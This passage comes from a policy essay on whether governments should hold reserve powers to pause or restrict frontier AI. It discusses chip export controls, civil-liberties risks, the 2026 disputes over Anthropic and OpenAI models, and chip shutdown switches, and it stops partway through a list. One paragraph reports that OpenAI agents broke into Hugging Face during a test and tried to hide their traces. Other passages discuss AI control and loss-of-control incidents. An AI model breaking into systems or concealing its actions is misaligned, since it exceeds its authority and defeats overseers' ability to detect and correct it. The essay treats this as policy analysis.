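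Some of the tools involved could already find flaws on a scale that no person could match. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, while symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Anyone can download these tools, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why further improvement from language models should call for extraordinary measures when society has already absorbed this one.

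They admit that the adjustment was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the harm. To make the next adjustment easier, they want experts to use AI to simulate attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which cannot afford a technology company's defences. They would also extend rewards for reporting flaws well beyond technology companies' products.

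Their plan for biology relies on the many steps needed to turn instructions into a weapon. An attacker must buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, governments could track access to dangerous materials and use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. They could also ask trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help and report which safeguards failed to stop them. But most of these defences are still only planned, and Narayanan told Cotra that the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI.

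Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident about cybersecurity. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that if there were evidence that attackers gained more than defenders as models improved, "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". At the time, he saw no such evidence in any field. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible that better AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They were not certain, but they thought the evidence was strong enough to justify urgent action.

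They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. This matters because much of their case against slowing development relied on the claim that AI does harm when people deploy it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so rules about how customers use finished models would not have prevented the break-in.

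Even so, they did not propose a power to halt development. They would invest in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They would also set standards for how AI companies organise their safety work, which they regard as an important way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. They say the incidents support their expectation that warnings will precede a catastrophe, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. That is only partly reassuring, because the agents were also "incompetent at hiding their traces" and their successors may hide them better.

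### How much of a dormant capacity they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a good deal of government involvement. In the joint essay for Asterisk, they backed audits, company reporting and more technical expertise in government. In May 2026 they ranked voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and said it could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. They also called US export controls on chips "a modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict sales of sensitive goods.

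Narayanan and Kapoor do not endorse export controls by calling them modest. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) gives hardware controls as an example of nonproliferation, which it argues governments should reject. In 2026 they still thought such controls did little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their view changed mainly on how intrusive the controls are.

| Part of a dormant capacity | Narayanan and Kapoor's position | Likely attitude to having it ready |
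|---|---|---|
| Expert staff, company reports and audits | Support | Favourable |
| Testing before release | Low on the scale of extraordinary measures if voluntary | Favourable, but without a power to block release |
| Chip export controls | Modest, but weak against the spread of dangerous capabilities | Tolerant, which might extend to records of chip shipments |
| Surveillance of data centres | Increasingly impractical as training gets cheaper | Doubtful |
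| Licences and limits on open-weight models | Oppose | Opposed without much stronger evidence |

The right-hand column is inference. If it is correct, they would accept most of Winter and Bullock's plan and little of the Off Switch.

They have nonetheless come close to endorsing a reserve power. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine an experiment in which AI enabled random high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan first answered that earlier tests should reveal the danger gradually, and that pausing AI would be one of the least effective responses compared with controlling the necessary materials. Cotra then asked what to do if there had been no earlier warning. Narayanan said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and open models were far enough behind for a pause to keep the ability from attackers.

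Cotra also asked whether a lever for restricting open models would be valuable. Narayanan saw "some value in having that lever" but asked what burden it would impose. Cotra's lever would have meant restricting open models in 2025 in case they proved dangerous in 2027, which is a much heavier burden than leaving a law unused. Narayanan's answer therefore does not settle whether an idle power would be acceptable. It does show that the burden would not be the only consideration, because Narayanan thinks governments lose legitimacy quickly if they restrict freedom to prevent speculative harms.

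The 2025 essay leaves a similar opening. It advises governments to promote open models cautiously for now, but also to "improve their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". Narayanan and Kapoor do not say what readiness would involve, but they have begun to work on detecting such a change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to provide early warning. Its researchers plan to give AI agents long, open-ended tasks at regular intervals. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents had written.

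### Building both kinds of defence

One reply is that a government can both invest in resilience and hold powers in reserve. Gruetzemacher (2026) offers a reason to do both in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The paper divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier investment in resilience can help, by leaving the AI fewer systems to attack. If it is possible but extremely costly, a government also needs to be able to respond.

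Much of the same work supports both defences. Winter and Bullock assume that a powerful technology with national security uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Experts who test a new model for hacking ability could warn hospitals about what to repair, and the same results could show whether a trigger had been met. Even a short restriction might help if defenders used the time to repair software. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", although they object to people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

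The reserve power and better defences can share expertise more easily than political attention. One remedy would be to put both in the same law, so that a legislature could not create the power without also funding the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about ordinary policymaking, which gives them some reason to consider this.

The same law could limit the power, for example by covering only training runs above a stated size and by having the power expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. It could also expressly exclude research publications and the movement of researchers. These limits would answer the questions that Kapoor and Narayanan put to proponents, and the narrowing of Feinstein's bill shows that legislators can write them.

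Precise limits would make the power less effective, though, because a fixed threshold goes out of date. Letting an agency revise the threshold, as Winter and Bullock suggest, avoids this problem but gives officials the open-ended authority that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Requiring a new vote for every extension protects liberty better, but the law might be out of date when someone needed it. No wording of the law can remove this conflict, and a later legislature could loosen the limits anyway.

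### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is easier to check, because the most advanced models require huge numbers of chips. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that laboratories behind the frontier could not use open-weight models to start recursive self-improvement because they lack the computing power for the research. If so, a government could stop frontier development without banning open-weight models. danielms discloses working for a company that serves such models.

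This is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor say about falling costs. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, but building a better model than any before it still takes a great deal of computing power. Control over chips could therefore slow the leading developers even if it did not stop others from reaching the leaders' earlier level. Chip controls are thus more promising for pacing AI development than for nonproliferation.

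The comparison between the United States and China gives this idea mixed support. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's, but the lead in research and development at only a few months. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow its research without losing its lead, because its advantage in chips would remain. A sceptic could reply that nine times the computing power has apparently produced only a short lead.

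However, Chinese developers have not had to rely on chips inside China, because they could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this in August, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, was reportedly looking for more chips to rent in Europe by early November (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

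In November this supply began to tighten. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve foreign capacity before the US government acted. That account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

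The government then extended its export controls to remote access, to stop companies from using cloud services to get around the limits on shipping chips (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*).

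These events show that Chinese developers depend heavily on Nvidia's chips and consider the alternatives inadequate, but not yet how far a shortage would set those developers back. Existing customers will lose access unless they obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them overseas.

Some restricted chips also get past the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have reached China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers containing banned chips inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would involve 256 chips,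 which is few for a leading developer but sixteen times what the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

Computing power is therefore a bottleneck, but developers can sometimes get around controls on it, and the US government has had to extend those controls to keep them effective. It first restricted where companies could ship chips and now also restricts who may rent them. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted this kind of expansion, though the new rule is still far from the control over research and publication that worries them most.

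### Models that people already have

None of these replies deals with models that developers have already released. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at other points in the supply chain. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. No government can recall these models, and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

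danielms's point about computing power is a reasonable answer to the fear that one of these models will improve itself beyond anyone's control. It is no answer to misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital needs a working copy of a model and enough computing power to run it, which is far less than it takes to train one. Against that person, a dormant capacity adds very little, and the hospital's own defences matter most.

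Waiting for a trigger also gives models more time to spread. Suppose evaluators find a dangerous ability in a closed model and the US government uses its reserve powers the same day. If the estimate of four to seven months is right, a comparable model could be free to download within that time. The government could forbid American developers to publish one, but Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Unless China agreed to similar limits, or its developers could not get enough chips, the restriction would only delay the danger. The value of the delay would depend on whether hospitals, software companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA were ready to use it.

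## The objection from civil liberties

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that restrictions on AI would achieve too little. Civil libertarians worry that the means of enforcing those restrictions could take away people's freedom even if no government ever used them to stop a model. If the civil libertarians are right, a dormant capacity is a more harmful precaution than its supporters suggest.

### How an unused power can reduce liberty

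The monitoring layer affects people before any emergency, because it has to collect information about them to work. That information could include proof of citizenship. In June 2026, the government issued an export order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, then advised AI developers and their customers to assess whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A company that wanted to be ready for the next order might have to ask everyone for such proof, including people who only want help with an essay. These records can leak, and officials can later use them for other purposes.

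An unused power can also change how people behave. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may agree to requests that have no legal force, or keep quiet about policies it dislikes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that if the White House vets models before release, it can block a company's revenue. Officials could start with sensible safety requests and later ask for changes in what a model may say. This effect is hard to measure or challenge in court, because when a company quietly complies, there is no order for a judge to review.

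Legislators who create a dormant enforcement power can choose its safeguards, but whoever wins later elections will control it. In the United States, a president who values the power can veto its repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. They use this point to argue against regulating AI too early, but it applies equally to powers that a government holds in reserve.

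The risk of abuse therefore grows the longer the power exists. Suppose, for illustration, that each new administration has a 5% chance of abusing it. The chance that at least one of *n* administrations does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 23% for five administrations and 40% for ten. Even someone who trusts the present government has reason to care how long the power lasts.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

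The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general problem in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless states become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he illustrates it by asking what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only a few people in every million wanted to destroy a city, civilisation could not survive unless governments watched everyone closely enough to catch each attempt in advance.

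Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious movements, and officers review whatever it flags. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, which is too little time for a state to build such a system. He therefore suggests that governments could develop the means of intrusive surveillance in advance but use them only lightly at first. The case for a dormant AI enforcement capacity follows the same reasoning, although most proposals involve monitoring chips and companies, not people's homes.

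Bostrom accepts that a system on standby would do some of the same harm as one in full use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a law that puts a camera in every home and lets the authorities switch it on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to use them out of panic or malice. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and says building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

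To reduce the risk, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency". Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could operate, and it would reveal only the facts needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed. For AI, an inspector might learn that a data centre had exceeded a limit on training without learning who its other customers were. Bostrom thinks cryptography might make such a system both effective and fairly hard to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The protection would last only as long as the parties stayed independent, and a government determined to abuse the system would have a strong reason to replace them.

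Bostrom adds that preparation could be good for liberty overall. If a government builds a careful system in calm times, it may not need the harsher one it would otherwise build in a crisis. He doesn't try to settle whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and he says almost nothing about the dangers because he considers them well known.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected to that omission when he read an early version of the paper. He argued that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new harms. He had also seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time. Citing the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law", he worried more broadly that a policy designed around an extreme but unlikely disaster may work badly in ordinary life. It is also very hard to weigh such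 a disaster against equally extreme and unlikely ones that stronger government might cause.

Hanson wrote about governance in general, but the warning applies directly to pausing AI. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level, and counts that tyranny as an existential risk too. Neither such a tyranny nor an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can compare their probabilities with much confidence. Hanson suggested improving the quality of governance first, so that people could gain more of its benefits without the harms. This is close to what Winter and Bullock want from expert staff and better information, but very different from an Off Switch.

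### How restraint can concentrate power

Some people who fear losing control of AI share the concern about tyranny. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the option to slow AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He also worries that many ways of using the brakes would put too much power in too few hands.

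The danger depends on who slows down. A company ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety work without anyone's permission, and this requires no new authority over other developers. But it gains only as much time as its lead allows, which may be very little. To get more time, several developers have to slow down together. Someone then has to check that they all comply and deal with those who don't, and whoever does this gains power over the whole field.

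Safety research makes the problem harder. A complete halt would treat every developer alike, but it could also stop researchers from learning how to make powerful models safe. If a regime allows some of that research to continue, officials have to decide which projects to approve. The approved projects might end up with the only access to the most capable systems, and the officials would have great influence over what those systems become.

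Carlsmith is more comfortable with regulation inside one country, because national governments already settle disputes of this kind. He compares it to the safety rules for aircraft and nuclear power. Slowing AI across borders troubles him more because no comparable authority exists, and he doubts that creating a world government would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI. He also fears that badly designed restraint would give authoritarian states an advantage.

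He concludes that every available way to restrain AI could sometimes do more harm than good, even if misaligned systems still posed a serious risk. Someone can therefore take the danger of extinction seriously, want the option of a slowdown, and still reject a particular version of it to protect liberty. Someone who thinks the danger is small has even more reason to be selective.

### Mueller's dilemma

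Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project thinks a global pause is a bad idea because it would probably fail, and because making it succeed would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

He expects failure because a pause needs every government and every company in the computer industry to comply. Countries such as the United States, China, Russia and India are unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to welcome foreign inspectors into their most advanced facilities. Each could gain a military or business advantage by cheating. Even if inspectors caught a powerful state cheating, the others would have no way to make it stop.

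Better verification methods might not help much. The Internet Governance Project once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that getting rival states to commit to such a body was hard, even when people knew what the body would need to do. The project also warns about security agencies, citing the US government's classification of encryption as a weapon in the 1970s. For decades afterwards, officials tried to keep strong encryption from civilians so that the government could continue to spy on them.

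Carlsmith partly answers the argument that states would cheat. Suppose a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and a lead may not be worth that. Both countries could then prefer to go slowly as long as each believed the other was doing so. They would need enough inspection to maintain that belief, but not a world authority to force them.

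This works only if both governments see the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary may rush ahead no matter what its rival does. The answer is therefore weakest if at least one major power remains unconvinced, as sceptics expect. In that case Mueller is probably right that a voluntary pause would fail.

### What inspectors would have to see

How much surveillance a government needs depends on what it is trying to stop. If it wants to stop only the largest training runs, it can ignore almost every computer in the world.

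An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed. If it averages 40% of that speed during training, it completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days. Dividing a limit on training operations by this figure gives roughly the number of chips a developer would need to reach the limit in that time.

| Limit on training (operations) | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
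|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | About 300 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | About 3,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | About 30,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | About 300,000 |

With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, regulators could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips. These are industrial buildings that draw tens of megawatts, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, compare power consumption with the operator's reports, and ask for records of the largest jobs. They would not have to read anyone's chatbot conversations or search university laboratories. Mueller's description of worldwide surveillance and control doesn't fit this scheme.

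But a narrow scheme is easy to evade. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips to reach the same limit, or could divide the work among several smaller sites. As training got cheaper, regulators would also have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more sites, which is the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

This helps explain why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is so strict. At the same assumed speed, the 16 chips that people could keep outside a monitored facility would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This wide margin is meant to prevent anyone from breaking the limit by collecting a modest number of hidden chips, but it would require inspections far beyond the leading companies.

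Even a narrow scheme would affect some people who never train a model. Large data centres serve many customers at once, and inspectors might need to know which customer is running which job to tell training from ordinary use. Cloud companies would then have to verify who their customers are. They already have a reason to do so, because they can't comply with the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies without knowing who is behind an account.

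Mueller's dilemma is therefore strongest against a lasting worldwide halt. A national power to pause the largest training runs for a few months would require much less surveillance, although it would not restrain developers abroad. A sceptic could accept the national power and reject the worldwide one, given some assurance that the first would not grow into the second.

### A sabotage law and a contract dispute

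Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt such assurances. They targeted an American AI company and involved laws that Congress had passed for other purposes.

Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude to the US military, and refused to drop terms that limited the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

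In the first, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government and had no reasonable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

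The second case depended on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. The law's definition of a supply chain risk includes the danger that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and similar threats, not an American company openly enforcing its contract. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument by two votes to one.

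ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the two judges in the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. An army does have good reason to avoid software that might refuse an instruction during a battle, whatever the supplier's motives.

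CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority reached this reading by taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no suggestion of bad intent. Anthropic's reasons for its actions were therefore irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in protecting such terms, but its concern is the same as Henderson's.

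The two rulings concern different statutes, and the August decision remained in force when the appeals court ruled, so whether the designation was an abuse is still in dispute. The designation also affected only government purchases, so Anthropic could go on training models and selling them to everyone else. The more worrying part for a dormant capacity is that the law's wording failed to confine the power it granted. If the dissent is right about the law's purpose, a power that Congress created against foreign saboteurs was used against a domestic supplier within eight years. The majority judges allowed this partly because they thought courts should defer to the Pentagon on national security, and a government would probably invoke national security when restricting a dangerous AI model too.

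### Two models withdrawn by letter

The June export order affected the public more directly, since it led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said his bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the models, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out the government's own assessments. A newspaper had reported that, before the order, the head of Amazon complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based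 on a phone call".

Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but none of them has to approve such a letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

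The official explanation for lifting the order was also brief. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. An outsider could not tell from this explanation what had changed in 18 days.

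Because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, some people suspected that the order was a punishment. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration denied any connection. Mythos's hacking ability also posed enough danger to hospitals and banks to worry a reasonable official. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is otherwise harshly critical of the administration, but its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

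Unclear powers are a problem partly because citizens can't tell a justified emergency measure from a vendetta without published reasons or a standard to compare them with. Nor can an honest official prove that the measure was justified.

### How a voluntary framework came to resemble licensing

The White House's voluntary testing scheme was based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval. A Just Security commentary on the order argued that a compulsory scheme would have needed statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block one without it.

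In practice, the government did not need to make the scheme compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration permitted a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

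OpenAI had agreed to wait, so it had no order to challenge. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler connected the two at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary route. This is the clearest example of a power changing behaviour while not in use.

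The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice, though no single step does. Its political opponents at the Foundation for American Innovation, which has close ties to the technology industry and the political right, published a similar argument on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. Its author had predicted earlier that month that the testing scheme would turn into mandatory approval.

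Secrecy makes it harder to judge how far this has gone. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration uses this secrecy to name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner", with early access to a new model before an election, and leaves the other party out. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

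A supporter of the scheme could reply that informal cooperation is less burdensome than a licensing law. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and OpenAI waited less than two weeks for permission. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also finds value in one part of the order, a government test that could measure when a model has become dangerous. The same test would be useful for a lawful trigger, but it would not by itself establish whether officials may act on the result or how a company could appeal.

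### Winter and Bullock's replies

To address the fear of abuse, Winter and Bullock want elected representatives to oversee the officials who hold the new capacities. They also prefer capacities that protect citizens without equally enabling threats to them.

Oversight by elected representatives did not prevent any of the disputed actions in 2026. Hegseth, Lutnick and Kessler all served an elected president. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler, but not until July, after the models were back online. Congress could have done more by requiring advance notice or refusing funding, though this takes a majority willing to oppose the president. Elections are a slow remedy for abuse, and a weaker one if officials use their control of AI to help themselves stay in office.

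The preference for protective capacities is more useful because it applies before anyone has to be trusted. Better security for model weights stops thieves and gives officials little power over anybody. But a government could use a register of every advanced chip to find either a dangerous project or its critics' computers. Officials with the power to withdraw a model can protect people from a harmful one, but they could also withdraw one they dislike. The preference still allows a restricting layer if its supporters can show that a particular power would help citizens more than it could hurt them.

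### Whether a bounded power would prevent improvised ones

A government that lacks a suitable power may stretch an old one, as the Commerce Department did in June. Supporters of a prepared power argue that liberty would be safer under a law that specifies who may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long. Winter and Bullock compare a government that waits to prepare until the danger is obvious to a student who studies all night before an exam.

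Several critics of the administration want such a law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties organisation, thinks the government needs enough leverage to slow or halt a release while others strengthen their defences. It says Congress could fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

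Their support suggests that concern for civil liberties does not always count against a restricting layer. These groups object mainly to secret and unlimited discretion, and they see writing a power into law as a way to reduce it. Any such law would also have to deal with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

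The supply chain case is a serious problem for this argument, because the 2018 law was itself a prepared power. Congress passed it well before the dispute, defined the risk it covered and named the court that would hear challenges. The Pentagon still applied it to a contract disagreement, and the court agreed. A new AI law could be applied in the same way if its trigger used a word as flexible as "manipulate".

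Court review also takes time. Judge Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the appeals court's ruling came almost seven months after it. The June order lasted 18 days. Judges can suspend an order sooner, but a short restriction could easily end before they decide whether it was lawful. A company that lost its best model during those weeks might never win back the customers who left. Requirements that apply immediately, such as publishing the evidence on the day of the order, would offer some protection that a later judgment cannot.

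A new law would leave the old powers in place unless Congress also limited them. An official who found the new procedure inconvenient could send another private letter. The Center for American Progress anticipates this and wants its safeguards to cover any attempt to restrict a model "regardless of the authority used". Without such a provision, a prepared power would give the government a second way to restrict AI, and a sceptic who accepted it to prevent improvised orders would gain very little.

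## Security risks of shutdown controls in chips, and designs meant to limit abuse

A remote shutdown control for AI chips gives hackers a target. Laws limiting which officials may use the control would not stop a hacker who has learned to send the same command. This risk begins when a company installs the first such chip, even if no government ever uses the control, so a dormant capacity carries it too.

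### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company called built-in shutdown controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers normally use several layers of protection so that one failure cannot disable a whole system. A switch wired into the chip would be a single point of failure that the owner could not remove. Nvidia also pointed out that CT scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors, as do AI laboratories.

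Nvidia had commercial reasons to say this. It wanted to keep selling to China, where the authorities had just questioned whether its chips were safe (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Customers anywhere might hesitate to buy a processor that a foreign government could turn off.

Nvidia wrote that no secret back door is a good one, but few researchers propose secret back doors. The main designs for shutdown controls are public, and their supporters want outsiders to inspect them. The point about a single failure still applies, because publishing a switch's design does not protect the key that operates it.

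### The precedent of encryption

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a way to recover the keys so investigators could listen in. Nvidia says this created a central weakness and destroyed users' confidence.

The most famous flaw in Clipper let users make encrypted calls that the government could not decode. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to find the right key, and the chip checked this field with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted a fake one. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people can escape a control than that outsiders can take it over.

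Governments renewed their requests for access to encrypted messages in the 2010s. In response, fifteen security experts argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that such access would make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that anyone who stored the keys would become a target. They also asked what a company should do when several governments demanded the same access.

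The warning became more concrete in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telecommunications companies and might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. US officials confirmed a month later that the hackers had copied some information covered by such orders. Public reports do not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, but a foreign state could benefit from Congress's 1994 decision to require phone companies to make wiretaps possible.

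Much of this experience applies to AI chips. A hostile government would want the key to its rivals' data centres, and other governments would probably demand their own key. The extra circuits would also add flaws, and a company cannot fix flaws in a chip's wiring with a software update.

The comparison is weaker on what an attacker gains. Someone who can read messages may do so unnoticed for years, and the victim can never make the information secret again. A shutdown is obvious at once, and if the chips are undamaged, their owner can restart them after regaining control. The keys also need different handling. Police make many data requests, often urgent, so someone has to keep the means of decryption within easy reach. An authority that signs one message a week could keep its key offline the rest of the time.

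However, an attacker who can stop chips can also choose when to stop them. A state might keep the ability secret until a war, when losing a data centre for three days could matter more than years of leaked messages.

### Chips that need regular permission

If chips are designed to stop when they receive a signed command, a thief who steals the signing key can stop them. With chips that stop when they no longer receive permission, the thief can instead keep them running against the authorities' wishes. To stop those chips, an attacker would have to destroy the key or block the permissions.

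Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a detailed design that uses permission. A command to stop might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, whereas a missing permission takes effect anywhere. The process has four steps:

1. A small circuit in the chip generates a random number.
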